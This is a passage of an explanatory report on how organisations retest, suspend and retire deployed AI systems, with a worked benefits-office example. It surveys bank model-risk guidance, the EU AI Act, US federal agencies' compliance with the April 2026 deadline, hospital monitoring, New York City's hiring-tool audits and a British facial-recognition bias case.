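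*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes a narrower use for expiring approvals in health care. If a system keeps learning while in use and nobody can find a way to monitor it, it might be licensed for only a short period and then have to pass validation again. Such systems are a good place to start using expiring approvals, because a test result is weak evidence about a system that has since changed.

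The main argument against letting approvals lapse is that it could interrupt service. If a tester falls ill and the report arrives two weeks late, the approval could expire for a reason unrelated to the AI. Staff would then have to sort about 5,000 claims by hand, which at the original error rate would cost an extra $50,000. If the office had kept only enough trained people to sort 2,000 claims a month, most claimants would have to wait. Frequent renewals can also become a formality, with an official signing many at once every December.

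Research ethics boards already reassess projects regularly. Eto and colleagues note that studies under the FDA's rules typically get a yearly review, and that a material change to an AI system may need a new approval. Once the research ends and the tool goes into ordinary use, responsibility passes to the institution that deploys it. The yearly review therefore stops at about the time the tool starts to affect the most people.

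An approval can also lapse in steps. The benefits office might require a test result two months before the approval's end date. If there is no adequate result by then, the AI would lose permission to sort the riskiest claims, and the office would suspend it after another two months. This seems better than a standing approval for a system that has serious effects on people and a working fallback, but a standing approval is enough for an assistant that corrects spelling.

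### Who should decide

The people who know an AI system best often have the most to lose if the organisation withdraws it. Banks faced this problem long before recent AI systems, because they use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much to hold in reserve.

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators issued SR 26-2, new guidance on such models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

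The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing in the organisation to get something changed. It is hard to find all three in one person. At the benefits office, the manager who chose the AI has standing but little independence. A junior statistician may have expertise and independence, but the manager can ignore the statistician's report. The office could solve this by having the statistician report directly to the director, who would have to reply in writing to any recommendation to restrict or withdraw the AI.

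The regulators add that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than how the bank arranges its departments. A small bank therefore does not have to create a separate validation unit, but banks can also more easily argue that a reviewer who works for the model's owner is independent enough.

SR 26-2 also describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, and the gap persists beyond the bank's own threshold, the bank may need to act. The regulators list three responses to a model that no longer performs as expected:

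- **An overlay** is a correction that people apply to the output, such as adding two percentage points to every predicted default rate.
- **An adjustment** changes the model.
- **Redevelopment** means rebuilding it.

A deployer that has bought its AI can usually apply only an overlay without the supplier's help. At the benefits office, an overlay would be a rule that every self-employed claim goes to a caseworker, whatever the AI recommends. The regulators accept overlays for bought models and want banks to base them on monitoring. The list doesn't include ending the model's use, although a bank is free to do so. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, which amounts to continuing with conditions.

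The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They define model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences. Harm to a rejected borrower that costs the bank nothing falls outside that definition, so other laws have to deal with it.

SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-moving. Banks should choose their own controls for these. A bank therefore has official advice on what to do when its credit-scoring model gets worse, but not when the language model that writes to its customers does. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI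 agents.

Some organisations may want an outside reviewer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review to be carried out by people outside the team that builds and deploys a system, to reduce conflicts of interest. The reviewer interviews everyone from senior leaders to users, examines the data and test results, and grades the whole system. One possible grade is that the reviewer had too little access to judge, and organisations that deploy a closed product should expect it. Internal reviewers usually get better access but have more reason to be lenient.

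Kim and colleagues tried the review on a company's tool for tagging documents and on a tool that a public agency was still testing for allocating housing assistance. The company had already stopped using its tool, so the review could not influence that decision. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. An outside reviewer can supply expertise and independence, but someone inside the organisation still needs the authority to act on the report. At the benefits office, the director could decide in ordinary cases. If the AI crosses a withdrawal threshold but the director wants to keep it, someone who did not sign the original approval should have to agree.

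### Duties to suspend and correct under the EU AI Act

US federal agencies must discontinue high-impact AI that doesn't follow M-25-21's minimum practices. The European Union's AI Act will impose a broader duty to suspend, which also covers private companies. This duty applies to "high-risk" systems, and the law's list of these includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

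*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the supplier's instructions and to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the supplier or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the supplier, and then the authority. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law.

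The deployer needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so it can't wait for proof. But the Act doesn't specify how many errors amount to a risk. Article 79 covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its definition of risk comes from the EU's general product rules, under which the danger must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A 7% error rate that mostly delays payments by a day would probably not qualify, but the 32% error rate for people writing in a second language might well, even with an overall average of 5%.

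Suppliers have a matching duty under *Article 20*. If a supplier has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the supplier must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem. This should help an office that notices its AI failing but can't examine how the system works.

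If a national authority evaluates a risky system and finds that it breaks the Act, the authority must order a correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its country. Under Article 82, an authority must also demand changes to a high-risk system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous, so passing every required test doesn't guarantee that a system can stay in use.

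Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The dates now in force are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities' procedure for risky systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties of suppliers and deployers for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
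| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The first date comes from *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under that article's procedure, the authority can do little about high-risk systems for now, because it has to find a breach of the Act and the requirements for those systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the rules were originally due to cover the listed uses in August 2026. Suppliers will still have to monitor their products after sale, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027.

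Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company that bought its hiring software in 2026 could remain exempt from the duty to suspend as long as the design stays much the same, which gives it a reason to delay major improvements. A public benefits office in an EU country, by contrast, would have to comply by August 2030 at the latest. Until then, its director can write the same duty into the approval, requiring staff to suspend the AI and tell the supplier if they see signs of serious harm.

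## Suspending or retiring a system

The director of the benefits office can suspend the AI only if the office has enough people to sort claims by hand, a way to turn off the AI without stopping payments, someone with the authority to turn it off, and a contract that lets the office stop using it. The office has to arrange all of this before it gets a bad test result.

### Enough people to do the work

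Suppose sorting a claim by hand takes five minutes. Sorting 10,000 claims a month then takes about 830 hours, the work of roughly six full-time caseworkers. After approving the AI, the office moved most of those caseworkers to other jobs, and the rest can sort only 2,000 claims a month.

A retest now finds an error rate of 12%. By the earlier break-even calculation, sorting by hand would save $40,000 a month, but only if staff could sort every claim. With the AI off, 8,000 claims a month would wait. If a month's wait does $50 of harm to each claimant, the first month's delays would do $400,000 of harm. The director would keep the AI running despite the failed test, and on these figures would be right to. The office in effect gave up its power to withdraw the AI when it reassigned the staff.

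The office could prepare to work without the AI more cheaply than by keeping six people idle. A written rule could handle renewals in which nothing has changed since the last claim. If those make up half of all claims, the office would need only three people for the rest. It could also switch the AI off for one day each quarter and have staff sort that day's claims, about 500 of them. This would show how many claims staff can clear, keep them in practice and update the manual error rate.

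Agencies that adopt Australia's technical standard must have plans to keep critical systems running during disruptions, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 33* includes testing those plans. A fallback is useful even if the AI never fails a test. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* recommends written manual procedures because cloud-based AI can go offline when a clinic has to time a treatment.

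### The switch, the person and the contract

AI is often one feature of a larger product. If the office has to shut down its whole case-management system to stop the AI from sorting claims, it will hesitate. The office needs a setting that turns off only the AI, and staff should test where claims go when the AI returns no result. If the software sends them to quick payment by default, the office would pay every claim unread after turning off the AI.

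The Australian government's model contract clauses require suppliers that help an agency develop an AI tool to include a "circuit breaker" that can stop the tool immediately, according to the law firm JWS (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* has a similar clause for off-the-shelf products.

The operations manager, who can order a suspension, needs a working login and a deputy to cover holidays. If only the supplier can switch the system off, the contract should state how quickly the supplier must respond.

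The contract also determines how hard it is to leave a supplier. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22 requires federal AI contracts to include protections against dependence on one supplier, such as knowledge transfer and portable data and models. Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance what would lead them to retire a system. The Australian template has an optional clause that gives cloud services a fixed term with no automatic renewal. The benefits office should negotiate what it pays during a suspension, because a full monthly fee on top of extra staff costs would give the director a reason to restart the AI too early.

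### A suspension from start to finish

Suppose a supplier's update makes the AI misread scanned payslips, and the overall error rate rises from 5% to 10%. The office discovers the higher error rate six weeks later, which is about the average delay with quarterly tests, but doesn't yet know the cause.

The operations manager turns off the sorting and records the time and the reason. Staff hold any quick payments that have not yet gone out and start sorting new claims by hand, beginning with urgent ones.

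When the system is stopped, caseworkers need to be told the same day, because the files they are working on still contain the AI's recommendations. The manager also tells the supplier, because other customers' systems may have the same fault. Claimants need to know how long payments will take and how to ask for an earlier decision to be checked.

The office saves the evidence before anyone repairs the system. It exports the logs, prompts and settings, pauses automatic deletion, and asks the supplier to keep both the faulty version and the one before it. If the supplier replaces the faulty version without keeping a copy, the office may lose its best means of finding out which claims the fault affected.

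Next, the office and the supplier look for the cause. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends understanding the precise cause before choosing how to change a model. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats retraining as an option to consider after an investigation rather than an automatic response. If the software misreads payslips, retraining it on six weeks of misread payslips could make it worse.

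When staff group the wrong answers by type of claim, they find that the extra errors all involve scanned payslips, which come with a fifth of claims. The director could now restart the AI for the other claims and have staff sort the affected 2,000 a month by hand. The office therefore needs the full fallback while it is working out which claims are affected, but the small one is enough once it knows.

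The director should set the conditions for returning the AI to full use before the supplier delivers its repair. One condition might be no more than 21 errors in 300 new claims, which would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 10% break-even point. A random 300 would include only about 60 claims with scanned payslips, so the office should also test a separate sample of such claims. It can run the repaired AI silently on the claims that staff are already sorting by hand, and have experienced caseworkers decide the right answers.

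### Return after repair or a new approval

A suspended system keeps its approval. It can return to use once the office has shown that the fault is gone and that the system is still essentially the one the director approved. Restoring the previous version would normally meet both conditions, and the baseline would stay at 5%.

If the supplier instead delivers a different model, or retrains the old one so heavily that it sorts many claims differently, the original tests no longer describe the system. *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every test done before the first deployment whenever someone refines a model. The benefits office would then need new results for each kind of error and each small group, and a new signature. Withdrawing a system ends its approval, so even an unchanged system would have to go through the whole process again.

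A manager with a backlog has good reason to call a new model a repair to avoid a new approval. The office can make this harder by setting a limit in advance. For example, it could require a new approval if the repaired system changes the outcome of more than 2% of stored claims, after allowing for chance variation and excluding the claims the repair was meant to correct. A suspension should also have an end date. It could become a withdrawal after, say, 90 days unless the director decides otherwise. Otherwise, the system could stay suspended for a year while the supplier keeps its access to claimants' data.

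### Which past decisions to recheck

Turning off the AI doesn't correct the claims it has already sorted. The office receives about 13,800 claims in six weeks. At a 10% error rate, the AI sorted about 1,380 of them wrongly. The fault caused about 690 of those errors, and the other 690 would have happened anyway.

The number of claims that staff must recheck to find those errors depends mostly on what the office recorded. The table assumes that one caseworker spends 20 minutes on each claim and always reaches the right answer.

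| What the office can establish | Claims to recheck | Hours of work | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the AI passed its last test, three months ago | 30,000 | 10,000 | 2,190 |
| When the fault began | 13,800 | 4,600 | 1,380 |
| When it began, and that it affects scanned payslips | 2,760 | 920 | 830 |
| Which claims the previous version sorts differently | 770 | 260 | 730 |

For the last row, the office reruns the affected claims through the previous version and rechecks only those the two versions send to different queues. The example assumes that the update caused 730 new errors and corrected 40 old ones. This method misses errors that both versions made, but those are part of the 5% the director had accepted. It works only if the supplier kept the old version and the office kept the original inputs.

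Rechecking all 13,800 claims at $75 an hour would cost $345,000. The 1,380 errors cost $276,000 at $200 each, so a full recheck would be hard to justify on cost alone. Rechecking only the 770 claims would cost about $19,000. The office may also be able to skip claims that went to a caseworker, because someone has already read those files and nobody can undo the delay. If 40% of claims went to caseworkers as usual, 8,280 of the 13,800 would be left to recheck.

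Cost shouldn't determine whether the office rechecks past claims if the fault left people without money they were owed. The office could invite claimants to ask for a recheck, but people who rarely appeal would probably miss out. If the office can't identify the affected claims, a better start is to recheck a few hundred at random, look for a pattern and then recheck every claim that fits it.

The Australian standard's criteria for retiring a system don't mention rechecking past decisions. The standard separately requires corrective action after incidents, which arguably includes rechecking, but an agency that retired its AI without declaring an incident could overlook this step.

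### What else stays behind

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "AI debris" for the effects of a system that continue after an organisation stops using it. The paper divides these effects into six kinds, each with a question that an auditor could answer from evidence. The last column of the table applies them to the benefits office.

| Kind of debris | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organisation, even if the AI never affected them? | New claimants refuse to apply online |
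| Accountability | Can the organisation name who is responsible for putting things right? | Nobody is in charge of the recheck |
| Capability | Could staff do the work competently today without the AI? | New caseworkers have never sorted a claim |
| Data | Do records still contain the AI's classifications? | A "needs closer look" label stays on a file |
| Procedure | Does the workflow still assume that the AI's outputs exist? | A form still asks for the AI's recommendation |
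| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | A family is still repaying money it never owed |

The evidence for these categories comes from two cases. In one, Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's résumés, but nobody has published an account of how the tool affected its recruiters afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on them is inferred.

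The Dutch case is much better documented. The tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after the system had ended, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is strong evidence that harm can outlast a system, but the inquiry condemned the authority's conduct more broadly, so the algorithm can't account for all of that harm. The case also provides little evidence about lost skills or leftover procedures.

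Two studies of colonoscopy give better evidence on skills, and they disagree. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI that points out polyps. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences such as patients' age, the study found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI use. However, three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a moderate decline.

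The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more worrying result from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. In the three months after four centres began using AI routinely, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of examinations without AI, down from 28.4% in the three months before. A change in patients or the season between the two periods could explain the drop. Sorting claims is also a different skill, so the benefits office would learn more from its own quarterly day without the AI.

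Other software may also depend on the retired system. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of European training material on AI and personal data, advises organisations to list everything that feeds data to the AI and everything that uses its outputs. Its example is a retired fraud detector that sends customers false alarms because someone left a connection running. At the benefits office, the fraud team could miss fraud if its software treats a missing AI score as a sign of low risk.

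### Closing the system down

The European chapter, which is not binding, recommends planning for retirement at the start of a project, telling everyone affected, and recording why the system ended and how well it was working. An organisation that replaces a critical system might briefly run the old and new ones together. If there is no replacement, it should first make sure that staff have adjusted to doing the work by hand.

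Agencies that adopt the Australian standard have firmer duties. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires them to decide which components to shut down or reuse, analyse the effects on services, and tell employees, partners and users. They must then disable the system, wipe or repurpose its equipment, keep compliance records and write a final report. The Digital Transformation Agency adds that agencies must shut down each AI agent and deal with its memory, tools and logs.

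The European chapter advises organisations to erase personal data they no longer need, including backups, but to first check whether the law requires them to keep it. The benefits office should also finish its recheck and any appeals before it erases the AI's inputs and outputs.

The office may be unable to delete some data. If the supplier trained a model on claimants' files, the model may retain personal details. M-25-22 requires contracts to ban suppliers from training commercial or public AI on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. Removing personal details from a trained model is difficult. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* explains that a health service would need records of which data influenced which model, and someone with the authority to decide what to remove.

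Frimpong proposes a procedure for withdrawing a system, from defining what triggers a withdrawal to recording the lessons learned. It covers much that the Australian criteria leave out, including redress for past decisions and a named officer responsible for the remaining risks. The paper reports no trial of the procedure.

Frimpong also doubts that many organisations would adopt the procedure voluntarily, because they would have to produce evidence that others could use against them. The paper suggests that large buyers or regulators should require it, with some legal protection for honest reporting, as in aviation. For a public benefits office's own systems, it is simpler for the director to write the recheck into the original approval and name who will carry it out, before there is a failure anyone wants to hide.

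## What organisations have done in practice

The first large trial of a comply-or-stop rule for AI took place in the US government. By 3 April 2026, federal agencies had to follow M-25-21's minimum practices for every high-impact use of AI or discontinue it. Counting uses that were not high-impact, agencies reported about 3,600 for 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

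### The April 2026 deadline

Most of the evidence comes from inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies must compile themselves and publish every year. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop also asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

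The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that the Department of Veterans Affairs had disclosed 174 high-impact AI tools, more than any other agency. The department's updated inventory listed 90 deployed tools, including AI that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the department had filled in all nine compliance fields for them. It had moved four other high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. A completed field shows that the department says it tested the AI, but not that the AI performed well, because M-25-21 sets no pass mark.

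Some agencies' statements were more favourable than their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory listed a high-impact use, in a pilot earlier in the year, as retired. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet federal standards, which could include uses that failed a test and uses that were only missing a form.

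Other agencies took uses out of the high-impact category. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. Reclassifying a use removes the duty to test it, so the reason matters, but FedScoop reports no reason for either agency's change. The changes may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is hardly a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

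Three agencies, including the Small Business Administration, had identified no high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to end any use for non-compliance, but its inventory doesn't sort uses by risk, so outsiders can't tell which ones the deadline covered.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Agencies have a reason to prefer reclassifying a tool, because they have to justify a waiver again every year.

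The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, because the department had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

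### Homeland Security and Justice after the deadline

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's January inventory listed 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that officials had exempted. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir product that uses generative AI to extract information for immigration officers from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE outputs only addresses, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision. That seems a narrow view, since a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

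Some of the uses that counted as high-impact went live without their safeguards. Agents at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by comparing their faces and fingerprints with government records. Eight months after agents began using it, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring protocols, and had not set up a fail-safe or a way to appeal. ICE also started scoring job applicants' résumés with an OpenAI model in January 2026, before it had finished the pre-deployment testing.

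The department published its update in late July, almost four months late, with most of the safeguard sections for high-impact uses filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Anex-Ries asked what had been happening with those tools between April and July. If their safeguards were missing in April, M-25-21 required the department to stop using them, and FedScoop reports no pause.

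The update also changed the status of several tools. ICE returned its licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, to pilot status, which largely exempts it from the minimum practices. ICE gave no reason and deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all marked "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, also without giving a reason, and erased safeguard sections it had completed. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this possibly the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence.

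A few entries improved. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. Bowman thought ICE described a translation tool's supplier, risks and protections well, but the same entry showed that the tool had been in use since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

By October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) still judged that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

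The Justice Department has published less. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses and other parts of the department were in a similar position. In August, four months after the deadline, the department still had no updated inventory. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said it had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory. The FBI said the others would appear in the next annual list, so until then outsiders cannot check how the bureau classified them.

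### Why agencies stopped or relabelled uses

An agency may stop using an AI system because the system performed badly in a test or because the agency hadn't done the required paperwork. Only the first case would show that test results affect approval.

| Agency | Use | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four high-impact uses | Back to pre-deployment, or retired | None reported |
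| Energy | Two Copilot products | No longer high-impact | None reported |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Records management system | No longer high-impact | None reported |
| Customs and Border Protection | Mobile identity tool for travellers | No longer high-impact | None |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | Search of visa records, with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | Outputs are not a principal basis for decisions |
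| ICE | Licence plate reader | Back to pilot | None |
| ICE | "Hurricane Score", which rated people's risk of absconding from 1 to 5 | Retired after about seven years | None reported |
| ICE | Résumé screening | Retired within about six months | None reported |

No entry in the table cites a bad test result. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. She may be right, but retiring a tool a few months after a compliance deadline could equally reflect a missing safeguard or a change in priorities. The public record shows that agencies completed forms, changed labels and retired some tools, but not that test results led to any of those decisions.

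The Small Business Administration is a clearer example of stopping for administrative reasons. By March 2025, each of the 21 AI uses on its internal 2024 list had been decommissioned or paused, or had never been deployed. Officials told Congress's audit office that the pause gave them time to check the uses against new executive orders and new managers' priorities. The agency did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, and it listed no high-impact uses. That September, its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

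The best hint that test results matter inside an agency comes from the FBI. Noyes said that a review board has each use of AI tested in several environments, and that for some uses the bureau has to "go back to the drawing board because it's just not ready". She named no system and gave no figures, and she may have been referring only to tools that were not yet in use.

M-25-21's firmest requirement to stop using an AI tool depends on whether the agency followed the required practices, so it could hardly have produced a different record. The deadline probably still did some good, because Veterans Affairs had to account for 90 tools one by one, and having to describe fail-safes may help staff notice which tools lack them.

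Staff shortages may undermine the safeguards that agencies have written down. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking the AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Agencies would need to review any approval that relied on such checks.

### What hospitals report

Hospitals have studied the problem for longer, yet researchers have published little about monitoring in ordinary care. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of what happens to medical AI after it is built. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but rarely described it in operation.

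A 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues, summarised by El Arab and colleagues, found that only nine of 39 sources on monitoring medical AI described a method that someone had tested or used in a clinic. Three sources discussed monitoring for fairness, and one of those described its use in practice. Another review found that 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning, while only 24% covered improving the system after deployment. Government frameworks also cover the first approval in much more detail than later ones.

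These counts cover only published work, so they can miss routine testing. A hospital that checks its sepsis alerts every quarter, for example, has little reason to write a paper about it. The 25 reviews also draw partly on the same sources, so El Arab and colleagues warn against treating agreement among them as independent confirmation.

Surveys of hospitals give a more favourable picture. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked a model for bias. The US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that about four in five hospitals using such models in 2024 evaluated or monitored them after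 adoption.

Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports. A hospital could honestly answer yes if it checked one model out of 20, or if someone glanced at the number of alerts once a year. The surveys also don't show what hospitals did with the results. Still, given these surveys, monitoring is probably more common than the published studies alone suggest.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of medical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and early testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes as soon as the software goes live, because a study may not mention an arrangement that exists. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, finding no reports of formal oversight in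 12 studies would be compatible with up to 22% of all such studies reporting it.

Health systems that explain why they dropped a tool mostly cite usefulness and cost. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, November 2026) describes tools that patients had ignored or that Epic's own products had made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown that used AI to watch for falls. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* describes a billing tool that FMOL Health in Louisiana abandoned before launch because it was far harder to install than the supplier had said. *AI regrets?*, also from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that another health system stopped pilots that had no proper governance, which is closer to the federal pattern of stopping for missing paperwork. Nebraska Medicine's cancer registry tool did fail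 on accuracy, but during a pilot.

These are sensible reasons to stop. A very accurate tool that nobody uses is a waste of money, and low use is something a hospital has measured. But dropping a tool because another one duplicates it carries a risk. If the benefits office's case-management supplier adds a free sorting feature, the director may drop the old AI to save the fee. The office would then be swapping an AI with a known error rate of 5% for one with no baseline and an unknown error rate.

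### New York City's yearly audit

New York City tried to make retesting compulsory for private employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

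The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule is statistically convenient, but it excludes the groups that ordinary monitoring is most likely to miss.

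The law sets no ratio at which the employer has to stop using the tool. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using it under this law, although federal discrimination law might still apply. The audit doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1. The employer therefore needs new evidence to renew the approval, but can renew it whatever the result.

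Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and the law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this. If an employer concludes that its recruiters make the real decisions and publishes nothing, outsiders can't distinguish that from a violation. Federal agencies have a similar incentive to conclude that an AI system's output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision.

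The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how well New York City had enforced its law on automated hiring tools. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints, but when the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. Complaints were also likely to be scarce because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked their applications.

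Making testing happen takes more than a deadline. Someone has to know which employers use the tools and check whether their audits exist, and the results have to have consequences. New York's law is weak on all three points, although yearly audits could still influence employers who would be embarrassed to publish a bad ratio.

### Stopping or replacing a live system

In some documented cases, evidence from a live system led to its suspension or replacement. The speed of the response varied greatly.

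British police can use software to compare a face, such as one from a security camera, with millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software lists possible matches above a chosen similarity threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. It measured how often a search returned a possible match for a person who was not in the database. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%.

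Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and greatly reduced it by raising the threshold. The Guardian (2025) reported that they reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were the right person, which the police needed to know to weigh the leads against the harm.

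By December 2025 the Home Office had bought replacement software and planned to try it in operation early in 2026. The Home Office said that independent tests had found no statistically significant bias in the new software. The old software was therefore still in use at least 15 months after the police knew the results. The forces that wanted the leads had successfully opposed the quick remedy, while innocent people whom the software wrongly suggested as suspects had no comparable say.

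In April 2020, early in the covid pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in response to complaints from nurses that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) later found that total daily alerts at Michigan and the other hospitals studied had risen by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert had risen from 9% to 21%.

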